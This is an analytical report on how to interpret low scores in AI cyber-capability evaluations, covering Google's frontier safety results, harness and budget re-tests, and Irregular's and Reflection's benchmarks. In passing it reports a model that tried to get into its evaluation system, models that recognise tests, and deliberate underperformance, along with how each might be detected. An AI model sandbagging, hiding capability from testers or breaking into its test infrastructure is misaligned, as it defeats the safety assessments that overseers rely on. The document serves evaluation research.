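Some of the increase may come from extra attempts, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the other models in Google's comparison had 10 to 30. But extra attempts cannot easily explain a rise from one hard solve, or none, to six. If the chance of success per attempt is fixed for each challenge, doubling the attempts at most doubles the expected number of challenges solved.

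Google also ran an older suite, part of which Phuong and colleagues had used in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of the suite's 76 easy challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google found that this suite gave little indication of progress, because two of its tiers had become too easy and the third was still too hard. The same model scored 8% on one set of "hard" challenges and 50% on another. Anyone who saw only the older suite's results could have missed the improvement that set off the alert.

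### Eleven of twelve, and a new zero

By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the original hard tier, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It solved two of them through shortcuts that the builders had not intended. Google counted both because its experts judged the shortcuts only slightly easier than the intended solutions and thought the model could probably have found the intended solutions too. Without these two, the score would be 9 of 12.

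Google had changed the conditions again. It made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and difficulty, and let the model search the web. With that many attempts, a score of 11 of 12 shows that the model can solve nearly all of these challenges, but not that it can do so reliably.

Google had expected the set to become too easy and had worked with the same outside firm on a harder one. The original challenges mostly test single skills, while the 13 new ones simulate complete attacks. In Google's example, the model must gather information, exploit a flaw, map the network and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the critical level, and it cited the result on the new challenges as confirmation.

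The number of attempts determines how much that zero rules out. Suppose a model gets through each of four stages 20% of the time, and so completes the whole attack in 0.16% of attempts. With ten attempts at each of 13 such challenges, the low end of Google's stated range, it would have an 81% chance of solving none. With 200 attempts at each, the high end, that chance would be below 2%.

The zero is also better evidence about autonomous attacks than about help for human attackers, which is what the critical level concerns. In June, Google had written that poor scores on its older suite could rule out full automation of attacks but not uplift, because people could still work faster at stages the suite did not cover. The new set partly answers that objection by covering more kinds of attack, but a person could still take over at the stage where the model fails. Outside testers found that Gemini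 3 Pro was faster than their human baselines at some well-defined tasks, although it had difficulty with hard ones.

Google's experts reviewed the solve counts alongside estimates of what past attacks had cost and how far AI could reduce those costs. But the two headline scores, 11 of 12 and 0 of 13, are at or near the ends of their scales. They place Gemini 3 Pro somewhere in the wide gap between solving hard single tasks and completing whole attacks.

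Version 3 of the framework, from September 2025, also changed the threshold for the critical level from a tenfold cost reduction to enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The findings of "not reached" in June and November are therefore not quite equivalent.

Google's latest assessment is the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the summary of Argon's frontier safety results could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. In Google's framework, "cannot rule out" is a formal verdict that a model may have reached a critical level, and it requires the company to take precautions as if the model had. Under that rule, a low solve rate is reassuring only if it is strong enough evidence to exclude the capability.

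Thezvi also reports that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise when it is being tested, and that evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. If a model performs below its ability because it recognises a test, more attempts under the same conditions may not reveal what it can do.

### How long the first score stayed useful

| Published | Model | Attempts per challenge | Original hard tier |
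|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | about 25 on average | 0 or 1 of 12 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 to 50 | 6 of 12 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 10 to 200 | 11 of 12 |

The first score, from March, was a poor guide to what Google's best model could do by June, and the whole tier was close to saturation within eight months. Part of the increase between March and June came from switching from a small, fast model to a larger one with extended reasoning, so it does not measure three months of technical progress.

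Results on the medium tier were not clearly an earlier warning. In March, the model had solved 4 of the 28 medium challenges, so harder work was not entirely out of reach. But that result gave no reason to expect six hard solves by June, when Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved half of each tier. If the medium solve rate did rise first, it rose between the two published results.

The medium tier gave firmer evidence that the models had improved. Counting each challenge as one trial, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.009 for the rise from 4 to 14 of 28. For the hard tier, it gives 0.014 if the first score was zero but 0.069 if it was one, so whether the improvement is significant at the usual 0.05 level depends on one disputed solve. All three values are rough because some challenges are variants of others and the number of attempts changed.

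The best early warning may have been a success in the hard tier. If the list of solved challenges is right, Gemini 2.0 Flash had already solved a hard challenge in one run out of ten, but readers could miss this because the results section reports zero for that tier.

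## Scores that rose when the harness or the budget changed

Google's scores on its hard tier rose mostly because it tested newer models. Other evaluators have sharply raised a low score with the same model by giving it a better harness, more attempts or a larger budget. Their re-tests help show how much of the low score was due to the model and how much to the test.

### Buffer overflows: from 5% to 100%

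In April 2024, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests for language models. Bhatt and colleagues generated small programs with planted flaws and asked models for an input that would exploit each one. On buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored about 5% and most models scored zero. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present state.

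The 5% was an average score that included partial credit, not a solve rate. A model earned half a point for overwriting the right piece of memory and a full point for putting the right value there. When Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, repeated the test with the original prompt, every success earned only half a point, so the solve rate in their repeat was zero.

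They thought that the format made the task unrealistically hard. The model had to read a whole program and reply with nothing but the attack input, so it could not write out its reasoning, run the program or check its arithmetic. Their own harness, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and automatic confirmation of success, with up to 16 steps per attempt. They ran the same models with both set-ups:

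| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |

The rise from 5% to 100% reflects both a different harness and more attempts, since the first figure comes from single attempts and the second from several. The harness accounted for most of the rise. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 2% to 71%, while twenty attempts with the original prompt reached only 20%.

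The headline rise from 24% to 76% on a second group of tests, which involved other kinds of memory corruption, is harder to interpret. Glazunov and Brand list GPT-4 Turbo's original score as 16%, so the 24% appears to belong to a different model. Better crash detection alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 32%. Naptime then added only four points on a single attempt, but over twenty attempts it reached 76%, compared with 42% for the original prompt. They also found that many of the programs could be crashed in an easy way that Meta had not intended. After they removed this flaw, the 76% fell to 55%.

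The re-test overturned Meta's finding that the models did badly on these tasks, but it weakened the forecast much less. Glazunov and Brand also thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work.

### InterCode-CTF: from 40% to 95%

InterCode-CTF consists of 100 challenges from a practice site for high-school students. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the set, describes such challenges as trial-and-error work, but the default harness allowed only ten turns. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 with that harness. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research later reported 81 of 85 solved, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024).

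The two results came from very different setups. Palisade used two OpenAI models, o1-preview to plan the work and GPT-4o to carry it out. It allowed five attempts and 30 turns, and installed tools that the model had tried to use. It also dropped 15 challenges. Twelve relied on internet resources that were no longer available, two required looking at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website.

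Palisade's control runs, all on the remaining 85 challenges, separate some of these changes:

| Model | Harness | Attempts per challenge | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | original design | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | original design | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | original design | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | original design | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | new | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, with o1-preview as planner | new | 5 | 81 |

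The new harness, using GPT-4o alone, solved 36 more challenges in five attempts than the old design did in ten. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 with the old design, so the switch to a newer model does not explain the rise.

Several changes to the harness contributed to the higher score. When the researchers undid them one at a time, the score fell by two to eight challenges, and it fell most when they went back to the old method of reading the model's commands. A very low score can result from several faults that would each look minor alone.

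In the original results, the model solved none of the four challenges about exploiting compiled programs. Palisade excluded three of them as broken, and its agent solved the fourth.

Contamination may have helped, because an agent sometimes produced flags from other challenges. When the researchers told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven took only a turn or two and may have been easy. But GPT-4o had the same training under both harnesses, so contamination cannot easily explain its rise from 43 to 79.

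### Palisade's competitions

Palisade next tried paying outsiders to get the best out of AI models. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two competitions that Palisade ran with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking contests. They cite the Naptime and InterCode re-tests as reasons not to rely on one team's results. (They name GPT-4o as the model behind InterCode's original 40%, but it did not exist in 2023.)

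The first competition, in March 2025, had 20 challenges, 48 hours and a $7,500 prize pool. All of them involved cryptography or the analysis of compiled programs, and a model could solve them without contacting another machine. The organisers aimed for a difficulty at which Palisade's older agent would solve about half the challenges.

Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the others solved 18, 14 and 14. The older agent solved 14, so the organisers had underestimated even a system they built themselves. The best AI agent came 20th among 403 registered teams, 158 of which solved at least one challenge.

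One of the teams that solved 19 challenges had spent about 500 hours developing its harness, and another had spent 17 hours. Palisade also solved 19 using Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, with a prompt for CTFs. The challenges were too easy to show whether the extra work helped. The teams also used different models and different harnesses, so the competition cannot show how much of their success came from elicitation.

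A week later, four AI agents, three of them from the first competition, entered a much larger contest with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 registered teams. The best agent solved 20 challenges (32%), which put it in the top 21% of teams that solved anything. Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had solved 95% of the challenges in the first competition, solved 5 of 62 (8%). About two-thirds of the new challenges required contact with an external machine, and Palisade had not designed its harness for that.

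The missing connection explains much of that drop, so the 8% understates the agent's ability. But the harness does not explain every failure. About 21 challenges did not need an external machine, and even if all five successes were among them, the agent failed about three-quarters of the challenges it could have attempted properly.

By late 2025, Palisade needed much less engineering to get a strong result. For *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three live competitions. They either pasted challenges into ChatGPT with a short prompt or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5 placed 25th of 368 active teams in the hardest event and in roughly the top 10% in the other two. A person sometimes had to show ChatGPT an error message before it corrected its solution, so the attempts were not fully autonomous.

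GPT-5 solved ten challenges across the three events, but the solve rate can't be calculated without the total number of challenges. A rank is useful because a model can leave most challenges in a very hard set unsolved and still beat most of the people who tried them. With human results on the same challenges, readers could tell whether a low solve rate is also a poor performance.

### When the budget stops the attempt

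AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a study, conducted with Irregular, that measured how much a larger budget helps. AISI and Irregular each ran part of their own private task sets on leading models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the limit in its open-weight comparison, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also added a tool that compresses the record of earlier work so that a model could continue after filling its working memory.

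Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as unsolved. Newer models made more use of the extra budget than older ones. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the harness, and warned that the samples were too small for precise success rates.

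Some of the harder tasks were solved only late in long attempts, so the gain is probably mostly in the upper difficulty tiers, but AISI does not report the gain by tier.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. To show what this could mean for risk, it describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. At that pace, going from 30% to 50% would take roughly 650 million tokens. A larger budget can therefore turn a near-zero score into a substantial one and still leave the evaluator unsure where the model's limit lies.

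AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so money was not the main obstacle at these budgets, although the total grows quickly with many tasks and repeats. AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at small budgets because few short attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

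The cheapest point on that curve is a sensible estimate of what an attack would cost. It is less suitable as a limit for ruling out a capability, because a well-funded attacker may pay for rare successes beyond it. A larger budget also lengthens estimated time horizons, and AISI tracks progress through its simulated networks at budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

### Fifteenth without a harness

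Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 models by their ability to attack computer systems with almost no help. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, gave each model a machine from which it could issue one command at a time, with no menu of tools. The paper's index averages each model's scores for finding flaws in compiled software and for progress through an intrusion into a defended network.

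Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with 80. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13, the average of its scores of 0 for finding flaws and 27 for the intrusion. Booz Allen then paired "Claude Sonnet" with an attack harness and wrote that it "rivaled" Mythos.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes the result as closing a 67-point gap, but 67 is only the difference between the two models' scores without the harness, not a new score for Sonnet with it. Sonnet may have matched Mythos only on the intrusion. If it had scored 86 there, as Mythos did, and still scored 0 for finding flaws, its index score would have been 43, enough for fourth place but far below 80.

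The re-test is good evidence that Sonnet's low score understated what someone could do with it, but it doesn't reliably show by how much. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result, since, as The Next Web points out, the company released the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks.

### Failures that do not show inability

An evaluator can look for other explanations of a failure by reading the transcript, which records the model's text, its commands and their output. An evaluator can also run a known-solvable check, in which a person or a script carries out a working solution through the same harness and under the same limits as the model. The limits have to match because they affect how hard the task is. Bhatt and colleagues generated a working input along with each of their random programs, so they knew that a solution existed, but producing that input without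 running code or writing out any reasoning was much harder than it would seem from the program alone.

Refusals are usually easy to find in a transcript, although a filter outside the model may leave only an error message. The evaluator can then rerun the task without the filter or with a version of the model permitted to do security work. In Booz Allen's tests, OpenAI's general model refused a task that involved avoiding detection, while a version tuned for cyber work carried it out. Evaluators can also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound suspicious. Meta found that one model refused 70% of them while several others refused fewer than 15%, so equally skilled models could get quite different scores.

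By late October, Booz Allen (2026) had extended its index to 30 models and marked those that would not attack without special authorisation from their provider. Evaluators should also exclude refusals when they estimate skill. If a model fails one challenge twenty times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success per attempt is 14%. If twelve of those failures were refusals, only eight attempts tested its skill, and the bound rises to 31%.

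When a budget is too small, the transcript ends while the model is still making progress. In the InterCode re-test, agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The evaluator can also plot successes against the budget used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, a larger budget would probably produce more solves. Time limits on single commands also matter. Cutting Palisade's limit from five minutes to ten seconds resulted in three fewer solves.

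Missing tools cause repeated error messages, such as a failed connection or a program that the system cannot find. Turtayev and colleagues responded to these errors by installing what the model had tried to run. Testing Palisade's harness on a challenge known to be solvable would have exposed its problem before the larger contest, because nobody could have completed the external challenges through it.

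Broken tasks are harder to recognise, because a model that fails an impossible challenge can look as if it is merely struggling. The best test is to run the known solution shortly before and after the model's attempts, since websites and software change. Unusual behaviour can also be a sign. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions that when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, the model tried to get into the evaluation system itself. When the target is a real product with no known flaw, the evaluator has no solution to run and can only confirm that the tools and connection work.

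The hardest cause to rule out is deliberate underperformance, in which a model intentionally fails a task it can do. A known solution proves that the task is possible but doesn't show whether the model tried to solve it. Evaluators can check whether the model has solved tasks of the same kind elsewhere, perhaps when the description sounded less like a test. They can also search the transcripts for places where the model writes about being tested or abandons an approach that was working. But if a model hid its intention well, its transcript would look like an ordinary failure, so a transcript without these signs is only weak evidence that the model tried.

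### The case for a fixed, modest set-up

Elicitation can go too far if the aim is to measure the model. If a harness contains its author's knowledge of how to attack a system, the score partly reflects that author's skill. In the Naptime tests, adding a one-sentence instruction to find and exploit a flaw raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts from 26% to as much as 72%. The instruction indicated what kind of solution to look for, though it didn't contain one.

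Booz Allen says it tested models with so little support to isolate each model's own ability. A simple, unchanging set-up also makes versions easier to compare and is cheaper and easier for others to repeat.

Despite these good reasons to keep a fixed set-up, it can suit some models better than others. GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o on InterCode's old design, which suggests that the design suited GPT-4 better. Newer models also gain more from additional tokens, so a comparison on a small fixed budget can understate progress from one version to the next.

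A very sparse set-up may also fail to distinguish between models. In a single attempt with Meta's original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1%. With Naptime, they scored 71% and 4%. The weaker model gained much less, which suggests that the harness was not solving the tasks by itself.

Evaluators can avoid choosing between the two approaches by running the old and new models with both the old and new harnesses. Results with the old harness show how the models compare under unchanged conditions, results with the new one show what each can do with better support, and the old model's gain shows how much the harness contributes. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind did part of this by running their challenges with both the company's own harness and the challenge vendor's.

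To judge how dangerous a model is, readers should give more weight to the score it gets with the best harness and budget an attacker could realistically have. An attacker can download a harness that someone else wrote, and the harm to the victim is the same whether the model or the harness made the attack succeed.

### What to publish with a low score

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. A report should also give the share of failed attempts that reached a limit. A larger budget might change little if the model stopped before reaching a limit in almost every attempt. If limits cut off most attempts, the score may reflect the budget more than the model's ability.

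The report should name the exact model version and any second model the harness uses, such as Palisade's planner. It should describe the tools and state whether the model could run programs and reach every machine it needed. Readers also need the scoring rule, including any partial credit, and the number of attempts behind each rate. The report should count refusals separately in each difficulty tier and note which safeguards were active.

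The evaluator should report how many of the unsolved challenges someone has completed through the same harness, and say so if nobody knows a solution. The report should also include how many challenges were excluded, why, and whether that happened before or after the evaluator saw the model's results. It should state whether anyone read the failed transcripts and what they found, including any sign that the model recognised the test. Publishing this doesn't reveal the content of any challenge, so evaluators can do it even when the test must stay private.

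## Irregular's Atomic Challenges across model generations

Scores on Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a private suite of single-objective hacking tasks, rose from low to high over several generations of models. Leading models scored near zero on the hard tier until mid-2025. By July 2026, two OpenAI models had each solved every medium and hard task at least once, though they still failed almost half the time on some kinds of task.

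Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells evaluations to the developers whose models it tests. OpenAI asked it to evaluate GPT-5, and Reflection, another AI developer, uses the same suites. Irregular therefore has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing developers. It also has one to say that older tests have become too easy, since it sells their harder replacements. Outsiders cannot check for either possible bias because the tasks are private.

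The tasks cover three domains: attacking a small simulated network, finding and exploiting flaws in software, and evasion (acting without setting off security tools). Each task has one goal but may take several steps. In a network task that OpenAI described in its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5, the model had to work out from log files how four machines communicated, then use this to get the flag from one of them.

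### How a SOLVE score becomes a tier

Irregular sorts tasks into tiers with SOLVE, its 0-to-10 score for a challenge with a known solution. Three of the four ratings behind the score combine narrower judgements. To rate how hard a flaw is to find, for example, the assessor considers how complicated it is, how many kinds of flaw are involved and how widely the relevant code is spread. Irregular then converts the total into a tier:

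| Score | Tier | Who can usually solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.9 | easy | a newcomer to security research |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | medium | an experienced researcher |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | hard | an expert researcher |
| 9.0 to 10 | expert | a top researcher |

The score depends on the setting as well as the flaw, so the same challenge can score lower if the solver gets the source code or a hint. It also depends on the assessor. Irregular acknowledges that experts may disagree, and one could rate a borderline task medium while another rates it hard, which matters when a tier contains only a few tasks.

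In Irregular's check against a hacking competition, SOLVE explained 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge. Even the time of the first solve explained only 88%, so SOLVE's result was close to the best it could have achieved. But this version of SOLVE covers finding and exploiting flaws in code the solver can read, and excludes other types of task, such as simulated network attacks. Irregular still uses SOLVE's bands for the tiers of its whole cyber set, so less evidence supports the labels on network and evasion tasks.

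### Scoring a whole operation

For longer attack scenarios, Irregular developed SOLVE+. It keeps the ratings for finding and exploiting flaws and adds four more abilities: gathering information, avoiding detection, deceiving people, and planning the operation. The assessor divides the scenario into steps and rates every ability except planning at each step. With *c* standing for each rating and *n* for the number of abilities, here five, Irregular calculates:

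step score = ln(Σ e^*c* − (*n* − 1))

Subtracting *n* − 1 stops abilities rated zero from adding to the score. The hardest ability contributes most to the score. A step rated 3.0 for exploitation and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2, while a step with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7. The same formula combines the step scores into a scenario score, and the assessor then adds one-fifth of the planning rating.

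A long scenario can therefore be much harder than any of its steps. Ten steps that each score 4.0 combine to 6.3, and planning can add as many as two more points. Irregular's worked example is a ten-step operation based on the methods of a Russian espionage group. Its hardest step scores 3.4, so every step is in the easy band, but the whole scenario scores 5.4, in the medium band.

Irregular assigns these scores before testing any model, and they describe difficulty for people. Irregular suggests they can also be used to estimate how much a model helps its user, since a model that completes an expert-level step supplies expert-level ability. But that estimate leaves out reliability, and a model that completes the step once in fifty attempts is much less useful than one that completes it every time.

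### From near zero to roughly 60%

In spring 2025, Irregular found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could not solve its hard challenges. In August, according to OpenAI, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, with a limit of 50 turns per attempt.

Pattern Labs concluded from the hard-tier failures that GPT-5 would give limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. Four tasks are very few to support that conclusion. A model that could solve half of all similar tasks would still fail all four in a random selection about 6% of the time. The medium tier also seems more relevant to a moderately skilled attacker, and GPT-5 solved 57% of its tasks, which would usually require an experienced researcher.

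GPT-5's failed attempts gave some warning of the results that followed. OpenAI reported that the model made significant progress on hard tasks it did not finish, and Irregular saw it identify the right approach but then fail to follow it.

In a trend Irregular published in December 2025, leading models averaged roughly 60% on the hard tier by late autumn. Their scores on the easy and medium tiers had risen steadily over the previous 18 months. Irregular cautions that each data point averages several of the most capable models of the time, and that the harnesses differed between points. It attributes the hard-tier rise to better reasoning, training data, harnesses and tools, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

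The average also doesn't show how the models differed. A score of 60% could mean that every model succeeded in 60% of its attempts, or that one almost always succeeded and others did so much less often. If the hard tier still contained only four tasks, two of them going from never solved to always solved would also account for 50 of the 60 points.

The trend also doesn't show how much of the rise came from the models, because a better harness can raise a score sharply, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. To separate the two causes, Irregular would need to run a mid-2025 model with a late-2025 harness.

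Irregular used a fixed set of tasks within each tier, so the rise in solve rates did not come from switching to easier tasks. Memorised solutions are also an unlikely cause, because Irregular wrote most of its challenges in-house and kept them private. The trend is good evidence that the best available combinations of model and harness had improved a great deal. That is enough to be worrying, because attackers can improve their harnesses too.

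Solve rates can rise this quickly without a sudden change in the models, because steady progress on individual steps can leave the rate on a hard tier near zero for a long time and then raise it quickly. If a model must complete five steps to solve a task, raising its success rate on each step from 50% to 90% raises its success rate on the whole task from 3% to 59%. On a two-step task, the same improvement would raise the rate from 25% to 81%.

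### Solved at least once, or solved reliably

Irregular's reports on individual OpenAI models are easier to interpret than the averaged trend. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* gives results for GPT-5.2-Codex, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved all the Atomic Challenges. In July, Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers the next model and gives new figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rates in each domain were:

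| Model | Network attack | Vulnerability research | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July report | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra report | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

In July, both models had an ever-solved rate of 100%, so this measure could not show differences between them or room for improvement. But their average success rates show that they had almost mastered the network tasks and still failed nearly half of their evasion attempts.

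GPT-6 Astra had higher averages than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three domains of the later report, but it never solved two of the 22 tasks. Both must be evasion tasks, because Astra averaged 100% in the other two domains. Its successes in evasion were therefore concentrated on fewer tasks. If the suite had seven equally weighted evasion tasks, Astra would have averaged 73% on the five it solved.

The fall from 22 to 20 is weak evidence that Astra had lost an ability. The share of challenges a model solves at least once can fall by chance even as the model becomes more reliable overall, and Irregular's reports do not give the number of attempts.

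GPT-5.6 Sol's scores differ by four to six points between the two reports. Irregular does not explain the difference, which could come from fresh attempts, different tasks or a new harness. The July gaps between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only one or two points, so they do not show which model was better at these tasks. Comparing models across the two reports could also mislead, because Astra's evasion score is four points below GPT-5.6 Sol's July score but one point above Sol's score in the later report.

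Evasion scores have stayed near 50% since GPT-5, while scores in the other two domains have approached or reached 100%. The comparison with GPT-5 is rough and may hide some progress at evasion, because GPT-5's averages probably included easy tasks and the later ones seem to cover only medium and hard tasks. But average evasion scores show no clear improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra, and a single score for the whole suite would hide this.

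### When the steps have to fit together

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks, stayed difficult for longer. *CyScenarioBench* explains that the suite's designers study real incidents, map the choices the attackers faced, and build new environments around those choices. Some contain monitoring tools that respond to the model's actions, or simulated employees whom the model must deceive. The model has to choose a route, keep track of what it has done and recover from mistakes. Irregular concedes that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and human behaviour of a real organisation.

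GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in about 80% of its attempts at network and vulnerability tasks but solved no scenarios. Compounding errors could explain part of the gap. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of eight steps would complete all eight 17% of the time. If three of the steps also required evasion, which the model achieved in 49% of attempts, the chance would fall to 2%, low enough that a short test might record no successes.

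Irregular attributed the failures to unreliable sequencing and adaptation rather than to a lack of the individual techniques. It added that other harnesses and elicitation methods might be needed to find the model's upper limit. The score of zero was therefore better evidence of how GPT-5.2-Codex performed in that configuration than of the most an attacker could achieve with it.

Later models made steady progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model completed some scenarios, and Irregular found that GPT-5.5 completed more, at a lower cost per success. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 had not solved, and its average success rate was 28%. Astra then solved 9 of 10 and averaged 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the report on Astra.

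An average success rate combines how many scenarios a model can solve with how reliably it solves them. If every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the average equals the ever-solved rate multiplied by the average success rate on the scenarios solved at least once. Applying this to Irregular's figures gives:

| Model | Scenarios ever solved | Average success on those scenarios | Average success on all scenarios |
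|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July report | 64% | 44% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 66% | 59% |

Astra appears to have improved in both respects. The comparison is approximate because the suite went from 11 scenarios to 10 and the number of attempts may also have changed.

OpenAI's tests show how much an ever-solved rate can depend on the number of attempts. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed a small network exercise in all 16 attempts. When OpenAI later ran 30 attempts, the system succeeded once, and OpenAI attributed the higher score to the extra attempts. A smaller version of GPT-5 succeeded in two of 30 attempts.

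OpenAI's main measure for these exercises is pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. With the standard estimate from 30 attempts, one success gives a pass@12 of 40% and two give 65%, although the average success rates are only 3% and 7%. A second success, which could easily be luck, therefore raises pass@12 by 25 points and the average by about three.

### One chance or many

An attacker looking for flaws in a program can often work on a private copy and retry unseen, so the ever-solved rate is a better guide than the average solve rate. The ever-solved rate on Irregular's vulnerability tasks was already 100% with GPT-5.5, so Astra's higher average would save attackers time and money but wouldn't make any more of those tasks solvable.

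For an intruder in a monitored network, the average success rate matters more than whether a model can solve a task at least once, particularly for evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every evasion task at least once, but that would be little help to an intruder whose first attempt set off an alarm.

Many attacks fall between these extremes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure ends the attack with probability *d*, perhaps because the defenders notice and remove the attacker. If the attacker keeps trying until one of those things happens, the overall chance of success is:

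*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The two models' average success rates on the scenarios they solved give these results:

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | *p* = 44% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | *p* = 66% (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 66% |
| 50% | 61% | 80% |
| 10% | 89% | 95% |

When the first failure ends the attack, the more reliable model leads by 22 points. When only one failure in ten ends it, the lead shrinks to 6 points. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker has the resources to continue. They also apply only to scenarios the model can solve, since retrying does not help if the true chance of success is zero.

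This affects how to read statements about risk. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol "remains unreliable" at carrying out many types of cyber operation on its own. OpenAI stated that in cybersecurity testing the GPT-5.6 models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened (well-defended) targets. OpenAI's statement is about whether the models could succeed at all, but only against strong defences. Irregular's covers more types of operation, but an unreliable model may still succeed occasionally, which may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

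An attacker can also try once against each of many victims. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 organisations has a 64% chance of breaking into at least one. The average success rate is the right measure for this attacker, but even a low average offers limited reassurance. Organisations could reduce the chance of a later success by warning one another after a failed attack.

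## Reflection's Beam: reading one model's results by difficulty tier

Beam, an open-weight model from the AI developer Reflection, failed easy hacking challenges that most similar models solved, yet it solved more of the hard ones than almost any of them. An overall solve rate would not have shown this. Anyone can download and alter Beam, so its failures also need more careful interpretation than those of a model that stays on its developer's servers.

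According to Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026), Reflection released Beam's weights on October 16, 2026. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reported that the company had planned to publish its safety results at the same time. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) is dated November, so the detailed results seem to have appeared after the release, when Reflection could no longer recall the model.

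### Fifty challenges

Reflection ran Beam and other open-weight models on 50 private challenges from Irregular: 40 Atomic Challenges, which test single skills, and 10 multi-stage scenarios from CyScenarioBench. Each model worked alone in a fresh sandbox without internet access, usually a Linux or Windows machine with standard security tools. In some challenges it could read the target's code, and in others it had to probe the target to learn about it. It could issue up to 1,000 commands and earned credit only if the platform verified the exact flag. The harness was Mirror, Reflection's general-purpose harness, which the company had not tuned for security work.

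| Tier | Challenges | Beam | All models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 solved (64%) | most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | about half solved | about half to two-thirds |
| Hard | 14 | second-highest number solved | 1 to 6 |
| Expert | 1 | not solved | one model solved it |

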